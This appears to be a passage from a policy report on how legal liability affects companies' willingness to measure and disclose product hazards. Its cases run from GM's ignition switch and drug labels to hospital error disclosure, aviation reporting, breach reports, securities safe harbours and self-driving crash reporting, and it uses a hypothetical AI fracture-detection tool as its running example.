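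The slides also show where the advice came from, quoting a 1999 memo by a DaimlerChrysler manager about a survey that the regulator wanted, to find out why some vehicles slipped from park into reverse. The manager listed as a "significant risk" that the survey could lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". He was treating lawsuits as a reason not to measure a hazard. People who expect liability to discourage testing can seldom document such a case. Lawyers for a man named Mraz used the memo against DaimlerChrysler at trial, and GM presented it to its engineers as an example of what not to write.

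By 2014 some GM employees took no notes in safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. Valukas found no lawyer who had given such an instruction, no witness who could name one, and no document containing it. He compared the supposed instruction to an urban myth. Many meetings left no clear record of who had attended or what they had decided, so the practice of not taking notes probably slowed GM's search for the fault. A court or regulator would also find the practice very hard to forbid, since nobody had ordered it.

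The fault came to light in a lawsuit, when an investigator working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and saw that GM had changed the part. GM's outside lawyers warned in the summer of 2013 that it risked punitive damages, because a plaintiff could argue that it had done essentially nothing for nine years, but this threat did not make GM quick to disclose. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a Senate subcommittee that GM took about ten months to recall the cars after its staff understood that the switch had changed. NHTSA (2014) complained that a GM team met on December 17, failed to agree to report the defect, and didn't meet again until January 31.

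GM paid the regulator the maximum penalty of $35 million, about $16 for each recalled vehicle. At $7,000 a vehicle it would have been about $15 billion, but the law capped the total. The order required GM to disavow parts of the writing guidance in its training. GM told Fox Business that its culture had changed since 2008 (*GM to engineers*). The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called Valukas's report a corporate defence against criminal charges and said it left out evidence that senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a criminal case over hiding the defect.

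Unlike asbestos and tobacco companies in their early years, GM had faced serious product liability for decades before it designed the switch. Of the four cases, GM's best fits the view that liability makes developers conceal hazards, at least in how employees wrote things down.

### What a later repair proves

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a repair, redesign or warning made after an accident to prove that the company was careless, that the product was defective or that it needed a warning. Without the rule, fixing a hazard would help the plaintiff argue that the company could have fixed it earlier. The plaintiff can still use the fix as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

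Suppose the software misses a girl's fracture in March, and in June the developer releases a version retrained on children's scans. Her family can't use the June version to prove that the March version was defective. But if a hospital hasn't updated and the old version misses a boy's fracture in July, his family can use it, because the rule covers only repairs made after the injury in the lawsuit.

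The rule also protects only the repair, not the knowledge behind it. Federal courts have mostly let plaintiffs use a company's post-accident tests and reports, reasoning that a test doesn't make anyone safer by itself. The rule doesn't cover emails written before the accident. A developer that finds and fixes a fault can therefore keep the fix out of the trial, but usually not the records that led to it.

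It isn't clear how much a rule excluding evidence of later repairs changes what companies do. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version to strict liability claims. The court thought it unrealistic to suppose that a mass producer would leave a product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of one repair from one jury. That reasoning is persuasive for a cheap repair, but less so for an optional test, which a company can put off without anyone noticing.

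### Warning people after the sale

If the developer had no reason to know about children's wrists when it sold the software, but its engineer finds the 6 in 100 a year later, in many states it has to tell its customers. In an early case, *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), GM had learned that the brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair cars that came in for service, but didn't tell the owners. Michigan's Supreme Court held that a maker that discovers a dangerous hidden defect shortly after the product goes on sale has a duty to warn. In *Feldman*, the court applied the same idea to drugs and said Lederle would have had to alert the doctors it had already supplied.

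The 1998 Restatement asks whether a reasonable seller would have sent a warning, and looks at four things:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people to warn, and they probably don't know about the risk
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is great enough to justify the trouble of sending one

A company that sells software to hospitals under contract would meet all four fairly easily, because it has a list of its customers and can email them in a day. A developer that has released a model's weights may not know who is running it.

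The duty to warn increases a developer's liability for staying silent once it has found a fault, which partly offsets its incentive to protect sales it has already made. The duty has less effect on a developer that hasn't looked for faults. The Restatement's commentary says that constant monitoring of products already in use is usually too burdensome to require, although drug makers have to do more. So a developer that tests its product after release and finds a fault takes on a duty to warn, while one that doesn't test may have no such duty until complaints come in.

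### Seventy side effects on a label

The easiest way to meet a duty to warn is to add another warning to the list. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (2011), Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan measured how long these lists are for American drugs. They used software to extract the side effects from more than 5,600 drug labels and found over half a million entries. The average label listed about 70. Commonly prescribed drugs averaged around 100, and one label had 525.

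No doctor can keep 70 side effects in mind for each drug she prescribes. Duke said that much of this labelling had less to do with how toxic the drugs were than with protecting manufacturers from lawsuits. The number of side effects listed doesn't prove that, because regulators also require companies to list them, and widely used drugs collect more reports of side effects. Unlike the fracture software's list of forty hazards, many drug labels give the rates seen in clinical trials, so a doctor with time to read can find out which effects are common.

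In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a worker burned by propane gas argued that the labels on the cylinders should have said more. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected his claim, observing that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". But a company drafting a label doesn't know which injury will lead to a lawsuit, and whoever is injured can always argue that one more sentence would have covered the risk. The company can lose a case by leaving out a risk, but will rarely lose one by listing too many.

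A regulator can also push a company to warn less, as the FDA did when it told Lederle to leave a warning about tooth discoloration off Declomycin for lack of evidence. The FDA was wrong, and the drug turned patients' teeth gray. Omitting warnings can also harm people.

### Cases that never reached a courtroom

All four histories come from companies that were caught, mostly through lawsuits. Lawsuits taught GM's engineers to write less, but also revealed what they had written. Plaintiffs' lawyers found the change in GM's switch and obtained Simpson's letters, and the Minnesota lawsuit opened most of the tobacco files.

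Notorious trials make written knowledge look more dangerous than it probably is. Suppose engineers at 1,000 companies each record a hazard in an email. If 900 of the companies fix the hazard or warn people, their emails sit unread in an archive. Of the 100 that do nothing, perhaps ten end up in a notorious trial where the jury sees the email. A lawyer who studies those ten trials will advise clients to stop writing such emails, although in this example the companies got into trouble by ignoring them. The lawyer also won't see companies that never measured the hazard, because they have no email to use as evidence.

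Ford and GM also had affordable repairs available, unlike a developer that can't reduce its error rate. Lederle is a closer match, because it could not stop Declomycin from staining teeth and could only warn doctors about it. It told the regulator, but the year in which doctors heard nothing weakened its case in court. None of the four histories includes a company that lost in court for giving its users an accurate failure rate. Such cases may exist, but a company that disclosed its failure rate would be less likely to end up in a famous trial.

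## Whether protection from lawsuits brings more reporting

Cases of companies that got caught don't show how those companies would have behaved without the threat of lawsuits. Better evidence comes from fields where legal exposure rose or fell, or where people disclosed despite it, and someone measured the results. Hospitals, aviation, cybersecurity and the stock market all provide such evidence, but none of it is about a company publishing its own product's failure rate.

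### A hospital system that admitted its errors

In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began investigating each malpractice claim first instead of sending it straight to defence lawyers. If it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation, and if it didn't, it explained why and fought the claim. The state gave it no immunity in return.

Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. They compared the years before the programme with those after February 2003, when it was fully running. (For the time to resolve a claim, the "after" period starts in July 2001.)

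| Monthly average, unless stated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Not all of this can be attributed to the programme, because the study had no comparison hospital, Michigan had tightened its malpractice law in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years. However, the health system's actuaries had predicted a stable claims rate, and the actual rate was more than 25% lower.

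The study also didn't count how often the hospital admitted errors. The share of claims the hospital paid fell from 50.5% before the change to 43% after, and Kachalia and colleagues accept that this may raise doubts about whether it disclosed every error. The closest measure of reporting is the number of incidents reported to its risk managers, which rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008. But that number had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, before the programme existed. At least staff didn't stop reporting once their reports could lead to an admission of fault.

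One reason may be that the health system generally settled in its own name. A malpractice payment made for a named doctor goes into a federal database that hospitals check when they hire. The health system gave up some of its own defences but generally kept Michigan's doctors out of this database. Patients could still sue the doctors individually.

Later research in Massachusetts was better designed. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, compared four hospitals that adopted similar programmes with others that did not. New claims and defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability trends worsened at none. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, found that only 5% of the events these programmes handled led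 to claims or lawsuits, and that the median payment was $75,000. Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020) note in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes* that not everyone has managed to copy the early programmes.

These studies are good evidence that admitting errors doesn't have to be ruinous, but they don't test whether immunity would produce more admissions. A hospital can also settle one injury at a time, whereas a developer that admits its software misreads 6 in 100 children's wrists gives evidence to every family whose child's wrist it misread. Michigan told patients about errors that had already injured them, not how often the hospital made such errors.

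### Apologies that patients can't use in court

*The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2019) reports that between 1999 and 2015, 39 states passed apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Michigan had no such law until 2011, so its hospitals admitted errors for about ten years without one.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested these laws with eight years of records from a large malpractice insurer, covering 90% of the country's doctors in one unnamed specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For other doctors, the number of claims stayed the same, but each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit and payouts more than doubled, according to a press release on Newswise.

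Viscusi's explanation is that patients can learn of a mistake from the apology. A patient who finds a sponge inside her already knows that the surgeon made a mistake, but one whose illness gets worse may blame bad luck until her doctor apologises. Though she can't quote the apology in court, she now knows to hire a lawyer and look for other evidence. Most of the laws also protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened to your son". An admission such as "I'm sorry, I missed the fracture" may still be used at trial.

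Other researchers got a different result for payouts. Ho and Liu found that payments were $32,342 (13%) lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of the field. Their data came from the federal database of malpractice payments, which leaves out claims where the patient got nothing. The insurer's records include those claims and show which ones became lawsuits, so they are probably the better guide to a doctor's overall risk. McMichael (2020), in *Insuring Apologies*, also found that the laws raised malpractice premiums by 10 to 16%.

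It isn't clear that the laws made doctors more open. McMichael told Commins (2019), in *Apology Not Accepted*, that he believes doctors apologise more when a law protects them, but the study measured claims and payments, not apologies. The insurer also recorded incidents that doctors reported before any patient had asked for money, and these reports might have answered the question. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi wrote in a 2016 draft that they set them aside because reporting was voluntary.

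The study is a reason to doubt that a law would protect AI developers if it only kept their published failure rates out of evidence. The nine-year-old's family could still read the "6 in 100" failure rate on the developer's website, realise why the software had missed the fracture, and pay an expert to prove it.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

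The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a reporting programme that waived penalties for people who reported incidents promptly. Aviators were still reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA history. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Anyone can report to it, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants, and NASA removes names before passing anything on.

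A reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use the report to punish her. If it learns of her mistake some other way, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. It waives the penalty because it treats the report as evidence of "a constructive attitude", according to its guide for drone operators, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*. NASA says the waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't reveal that she is unqualified, she had no other violation in the past five years, and she reports within ten days. Accidents and crimes get neither protection, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

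The programme protects individuals from a regulator, but it does not shield airlines or aircraft makers from lawsuits or limit what they owe passengers after a crash.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received about two million reports. It is hard to say how many of them resulted from the waiver, because every American pilot has been eligible from the start, which leaves no comparison group. The switch from the FAA to NASA suggests that who receives the reports matters at least as much as the waiver, since aviators had distrusted the FAA's scheme even though it already offered one.

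The reports are useful because they describe near misses that leave no wreckage. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the example of an engine that fails during takeoff. Investigators can learn a lot from flights on which the pilot reacted in time, but only if someone reports them.

But the number of reports doesn't show how often failures happen. Suppose pilots at one airline make 1,000 altitude errors a year and report 30% of them, while pilots at another make 2,000 and report 10%. The second airline looks safer because it files 200 reports and the first files 300, although its pilots made twice as many errors. Pilots also have more reason to report a mistake that the FAA might detect, because the waiver is worth more to them. Two people on the same flight may report the same event, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online*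 says the agency doesn't verify what they write.

Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents along the same lines. Anonymity would be harder to arrange for AI, because a report about a misread altitude is useful without the airline's name, but a hospital needs to know which product misreads images of children's wrists. Naming the product would expose the developer to lawsuits, and would probably identify the engineer who reported the problem if only three people in the company had seen the test.

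### Breach investigations without a written report

In cybersecurity, protection shrank. After hackers stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, an outside security firm wrote a report on how they had got in. The bank said the report was protected because its lawyers had commissioned it for litigation. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give it to the customers who were suing.

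Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One lawyer said that clients received written reports in 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, but now received none in at least 75% of cases. An investigator said that fewer than 5% of cases had a formal report, "because in such a report we would have to document all the screw ups".

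Many lawyers have the investigators brief the client by phone instead. Investigators complained that this works badly when the advice includes a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, or when the person who took the call leaves the company. Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations, because if the investigators recommend nine fixes and the client makes three, the other six become evidence after the next breach. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company had good security and the hackers got in anyway, so breaches that result from poor security are less likely to be documented in a written report.

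Security tests that a company runs before any breach are closer to an AI developer's pre-release tests. Most lawyers doubted that they could keep such tests out of court, but most interviewees thought companies would continue testing, because preventing a breach matters more than avoiding an awkward document. The lawyers edit the results, though. One recalled telling the security firm to leave an assessment full of red warnings as a draft. This suggests that fear of litigation is more likely to soften a developer's test reports than to stop its tests.

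Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They took notes instead of recording, because recording made people uncomfortable, and they didn't interview companies' own general counsels. Breach lawyers may also exaggerate the danger of written reports, since keeping documents out of court is part of what they sell. These lawyers' advice hasn't softened since the study. By 2025, lawyers at the firm Greenberg Traurig were telling clients to assume that communications with forensic investigators would not be privileged, according to the blog post *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025).

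Companies wrote less when protection fell. But the reports they wrote before 2020 were meant to stay secret, so the public had not necessarily learned more when protection was stronger. The change has mainly hurt the companies' own security staff and insurers.

### Forecasts for investors

Listed companies provide the best statistics, because their forecasts have dates and researchers can count them. Before 1995, a company that forecast higher profits and then missed the target risked a lawsuit from shareholders. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability for a statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the result different. Even if the company does neither, shareholders lose unless they prove that it knew the statement was false. The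 rule applies only to private lawsuits, and it doesn't cover cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or statements about the past.

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied roughly 500 computer and drug companies before and after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. In the year after the act passed, more of these companies issued sales and profit forecasts, and they issued more forecasts each. The increase was larger at companies that faced a higher risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if the act caused it, and the forecasts didn't become less accurate. But the act also made shareholder suits harder to bring in other ways, and it took effect during a technology boom, when executives had a lot of good news to announce.

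Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, found that companies gave early warning of about 25% of very disappointing quarterly results, but of fewer than 10% of other results. Skinner attributed this to fear of lawsuits. If a stock is going to fall by $10 when the news comes out, and a million shares change hands each day, each day of delay could add $10 million to the losses that buyers sue over.

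If that is right, protecting companies from lawsuits should reduce early warnings. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that it did. Companies issued fewer forecasts when their risk of being sued fell and more when it rose, and the effect was concentrated in forecasts of bad news. The study compared companies affected by three legal changes with companies that were not. One change was a 1999 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states that made shareholder fraud suits harder to bring there. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a boom or a crash would have affected both groups.

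Two other studies suggest the opposite, that lawsuits discourage disclosure. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 class actions over companies' disclosures and found that the sued companies disclosed less afterwards. Such companies are often in trouble for other reasons, which may explain part of the drop. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that after a state restricted derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, companies there issued more forecasts and wrote longer annual reports. However, *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found no sign that these laws had reduced derivative suits, so something else may have caused the extra disclosure.

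These results conflict less if we separate lawsuits over withheld information from lawsuits over published information. Shareholders who bought at an inflated price can sue because the company withheld bad news, so the threat of that suit encourages early disclosure. Shareholders can sue over a missed forecast only if the company published one, which gives companies a reason not to publish forecasts. Failure-to-warn claims resemble the first kind of suit. Suits in which a developer's published test helps to prove that its design was defective resemble the second. A law that blocked both kinds could therefore increase or decrease disclosure.

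### Warnings written for judges

The safe harbour also led companies to publish pages of cautions, and studies of their quality have had mixed results. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) examined the risks companies listed in their annual reports. While listing them was voluntary, companies at high risk of lawsuits listed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than companies at low risk. The high-risk companies' lists also gave investors more information about how risky each company was. So the protection did lead the companies that needed it most to disclose some useful information.

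Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, found that judges and the SEC were less likely to fault a company's risk warnings when the warnings were long and full of standard language. That finding gives lawyers a reason to lengthen warnings, much as drug makers lengthen the list of side effects on a label.

A standard warning may not protect a company from a lawsuit if the danger has already arrived. Google's parent company told shareholders that its risk factors hadn't materially changed, although it had already found a bug that exposed users' private data. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let the shareholders sue. By the same reasoning, a warning that software "may produce inaccurate results" could mislead if the developer already knows the software is wrong on 6 in 100 children's scans.

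The 1995 rule itself would do little to protect a developer that discloses a known failure rate. It could protect a forecast from shareholder lawsuits, such as "We expect our error rate to fall below 1 in 100 next year," but it doesn't cover the result of a completed test, such as "Wrong on 2 of 100 adult wrist scans, in a test of 5,000." The rule also wouldn't affect a lawsuit by a patient.

### Protecting the person and protecting the firm

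A pilot who drifts off her altitude gains nothing by hiding it. She keeps quiet mainly because she fears for her licence, so removing the penalty removes most of her reason for silence. A company that hides a bad test result also protects its sales. In the scan illustration, a developer that owed no damages still gained $3.78 per potential scan by concealing the $50 result, and immunity would not change that gain. The nearest real example is the western companies that held back bad news after 1999, when protection removed one of their reasons to disclose it but left their reasons for silence in place.

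Protecting individuals who report can also leave the company's liability in place. An airline still pays for a crash after its pilots report their near misses, so it has a reason to prevent crashes. An engineer at an AI developer could be given similar protection for sending the children's results to an outside body, but the protection would have to bind her employer, which the FAA's waiver doesn't do. The bills that offer AI developers a safe harbour mostly protect the firm instead, while incident-reporting laws require it to report incidents.

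Who receives the report also matters. Apology laws protect an individual, like the aviation scheme, but under apology laws the doctor reports to the one person who can sue her.

| Setting | Who was protected | From what | Who received the report | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan hospitals, from 2001 | Staff, in part; the hospital had no immunity | Payments recorded against named doctors | Injured patients | Lawsuit rate fell by 65%; staff reported more incidents, a rise that had begun earlier |
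| State apology laws | Doctors | Use of an apology as evidence | Patients | Non-surgeons' claims were 46% more likely to become lawsuits; the study did not count apologies |
| Aviation reporting, from 1976 | Pilots and other individuals | FAA penalties for inadvertent violations | NASA, which removes names | About two million reports by 2023, with no comparison group |
| Breach reports, after 2020 | Hacked companies, which lost protection | Use of investigators' reports in lawsuits | The company and its lawyers | Fewer written reports, according to interviews |
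| Securities safe harbour, 1995 | Listed companies and their executives | Investors' suits over forecasts | Investors | More forecasts, and no less accurate |
| Appeals court ruling, 1999 | Listed companies in western states | Investors' fraud suits | Investors | Fewer forecasts, mainly of bad news |
| State limits on derivative suits | Directors and executives | Suits on the company's behalf | Investors | More forecasts and longer reports, though the laws may not have reduced suits |

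## What self-driving companies report about failures

Carmakers and robotaxi companies have to report failures of their own products. The law treats two versions of much the same technology differently, depending mainly on whether a person supervises the driving. Engineers sort automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises, and that person is normally responsible for a crash. Tesla's Autopilot and, despite its name, the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both Level 2 systems. At Level 3 the car drives, but a person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 robotaxi, such as those run by Google's sister company Waymo, has no human driver, so the company is responsible for a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a similar division, while American states mostly leave the question to ordinary lawsuits.

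If liability makes developers candid, robotaxi companies should disclose more than makers of driver assistance do, and less if it makes them secretive.

### Miles per disengagement

Starting in 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements each year. A disengagement meant that autonomous driving ended because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. In a car with no driver, it meant that the technology was shut off to protect people in or near the car. The companies also reported their test miles, and journalists used the two numbers to calculate disengagement rates every year.

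The number of takeovers a company reports depends heavily on where its cars drive. A test driver has far fewer reasons to take over during an hour on a quiet suburban road than during an hour among the cyclists and double-parked vans of downtown San Francisco. A nervous driver also takes over sooner than a relaxed one. Someone then has to decide which takeovers count, since not all of them are necessary for safety. If the driver braked for a cyclist, an engineer may have to simulate the scene to find out whether the car would have braked without help.

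Apple's filing for 2018 showed how much that decision matters. Over the whole year Apple averaged about one disengagement per mile. In July it began counting only "important" disengagements, and by that method it had 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Its cars can't have improved that much over a summer, so much of the difference must come from the new way of counting. Baidu, a Chinese company, went from about 206 miles per disengagement in 2018 to about 18,050 in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo at about 13,200.

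Companies cited the disengagement rate when it suited them. In early 2017 Waymo announced in a blog post that its rate had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles, and presented this as progress. In February 2020, just as Baidu passed it, Waymo said the measure gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities or how it compared with others. A month earlier Kyle Vogt of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. Waymo's timing seems somewhat self-interested, but its criticism was correct. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also described the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), its announcement of the last set.

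### How the careful company comes last

Suppose two companies each test identical software for 100,000 miles on the same streets. Each company's cars get into 100 doubtful situations, and in five of those the car will crash unless the test driver takes over. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, and it reports every takeover. The second tells its drivers to wait and see whether the software can handle the situation before taking over.

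| | Cautious company | Bold company |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 80 | 20 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Crashes its drivers prevent | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Crashes | 0 | 1 |

The cautious company looks four times worse, although its software is the same and it is the only one that hasn't hit anybody. If it moves its tests downtown, where doubtful situations are twice as common, its figure falls to 625 miles. It could catch up fastest by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, but that would make its tests more dangerous.

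The reports also left out most of the automated driving on California's roads. Companies did not have to report disengagements for cars they ran under a deployment permit, which they needed before they could charge passengers. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The last reports covered about 9 million test miles by all companies together. The reporting requirement therefore ended at roughly the point when customers had most reason to want the figure. Companies never had to report disengagements for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's FSD.

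### What California counts now

On April 28, 2026, the state abolished disengagement reports and adopted four other measures. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others took effect in the following months.

| Measure | What a company has to report | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active lane, can't continue, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployed |
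| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), slowing by more than 5 metres per second each second for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably and a person in the car takes over | Testing and deployed |
| Miles travelled | All of them | Testing and deployed |

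Mileage lets readers convert the other numbers into rates. If a robotaxi company reports 40 immobilisations in 2 million miles, its cars get stuck about once every 50,000 miles. California will have such a figure for the first time for cars that carry paying passengers. An insurer would also need this kind of data to set the premium that Geistfeld wanted carmakers to disclose. For each immobilisation, the company must also report the speed limit, how many minutes the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or sat on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck at once. The last item could be the most revealing, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and may fail for the same reason at the same time.

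That happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Many of the stops might not count as immobilisations under the new definition, because a remote worker who only advises a car, leaving it to drive itself away, isn't driving it. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars ultimately completed their trips.

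Under the hard-braking rule, a sensor measures whether the car crossed the threshold, so the result doesn't depend on how nervous the test driver is. The rule also addresses a common type of accident. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and braking hard for no good reason makes them more likely. Sometimes hard braking is correct, such as when a child is in the road. The company has to report what kind of object the car's software identified, which helps to distinguish necessary braking from phantom braking. The rule's speed threshold is a bigger drawback, because much of San Francisco has a 25 mph speed limit and phantom braking there will go unreported.

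System failures are the closest thing to the old disengagements, and companies still have some discretion over what counts as one. A car with a dead sensor has malfunctioned. But if every sensor works and the car classifies a cyclist as a shadow with high confidence, the company can argue that nothing malfunctioned, much as the fracture software's developer could argue that it ran exactly as designed. If a safety driver takes over in time, there is no crash to report either, although the old rule, despite its faults, covered such takeovers.

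Companies must also send the DMV crash reports for both test and deployed cars, in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its own reporting requirement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents these rules as a gain in transparency. They mostly are for robotaxis, but they still don't cover driver-assistance systems.

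### Waymo's permit application

In October 2021 the DMV told Waymo that someone had asked to see Waymo's application to run driverless cars for the public. The DMV let Waymo black out what the company considered trade secrets. When the requester objected, Waymo withdrew some of its redactions, and the DMV said it would release the remaining blacked-out material unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued in January 2022.

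GovTech's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times article, reports that Waymo wanted to withhold descriptions of crashes. The company also wanted to withhold how it would handle emergencies, what it would do if a robotaxi drove somewhere it wasn't supposed to go, and how well its cars coped with San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills. Waymo argued that releasing trade secrets would have "a chilling effect across the industry" because companies would stop investing in California.

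In the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Order to Show Cause* (2022), Judge Shelleyanne Chang granted a preliminary injunction and called Waymo's chance of winning the case "very high". But the DMV didn't oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared, so nobody argued that the public might need the information to judge whether the cars were safe. Waymo told Gizmodo that it would keep sharing safety data, but that the detailed technical information it gives regulators isn't always suitable for the public.

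The company's argument was about rivals, not lawsuits. It is believable for the emergency procedures but weaker for the crash descriptions, which would probably interest an injured person's lawyer more than a competing engineer. Either way, the company that would pay for its driverless cars' crashes went to court to keep the public from seeing safety information that its regulator already had.

### Cruise's account of October 2, 2023

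On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then drove on, dragging her underneath it for 20 feet.

No human driver was at the wheel to share the blame for the 20 feet of dragging, and Cruise largely left it out of its account to regulators. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging began. A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the whole video, that bad internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and didn't find that employees had set out to deceive them. This charitable reading doesn't explain why Cruise's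 written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also omitted the dragging.

Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report. It reportedly settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million. None of these sums would have put Cruise out of business, since GM had spent billions on it. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and GM stopped funding the service.

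So a company that was liable for its cars hid the worst thing one of them had done, and a regulator punished it far more heavily than the courts did. The prospect of such a heavy punishment may also have given the company a motive to hide the facts. The DMV's only formal sanctions then were to suspend or revoke a permit, so a company that honestly reported one terrible accident could lose its whole business in the state. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can instead limit a fleet's size, hours or territory, or keep it off the road in bad weather. A company that expects to lose its night-time service for two months has less reason to withhold video of an accident.

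### Seventeen robotaxi crashes

Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on at impact or shortly before. For Level 2 systems, reporting depends on whether someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle was towed. NHTSA publishes the reports, including a short narrative of each crash, but companies can ask the agency to withhold details as confidential business information.

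Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in every car. It had NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, withhold the written description of every crash, while Waymo, Zoox and the other robotaxi operators published theirs. Tesla said it would "suffer financial harm" if its data came out, because competitors could use the data to judge its progress.

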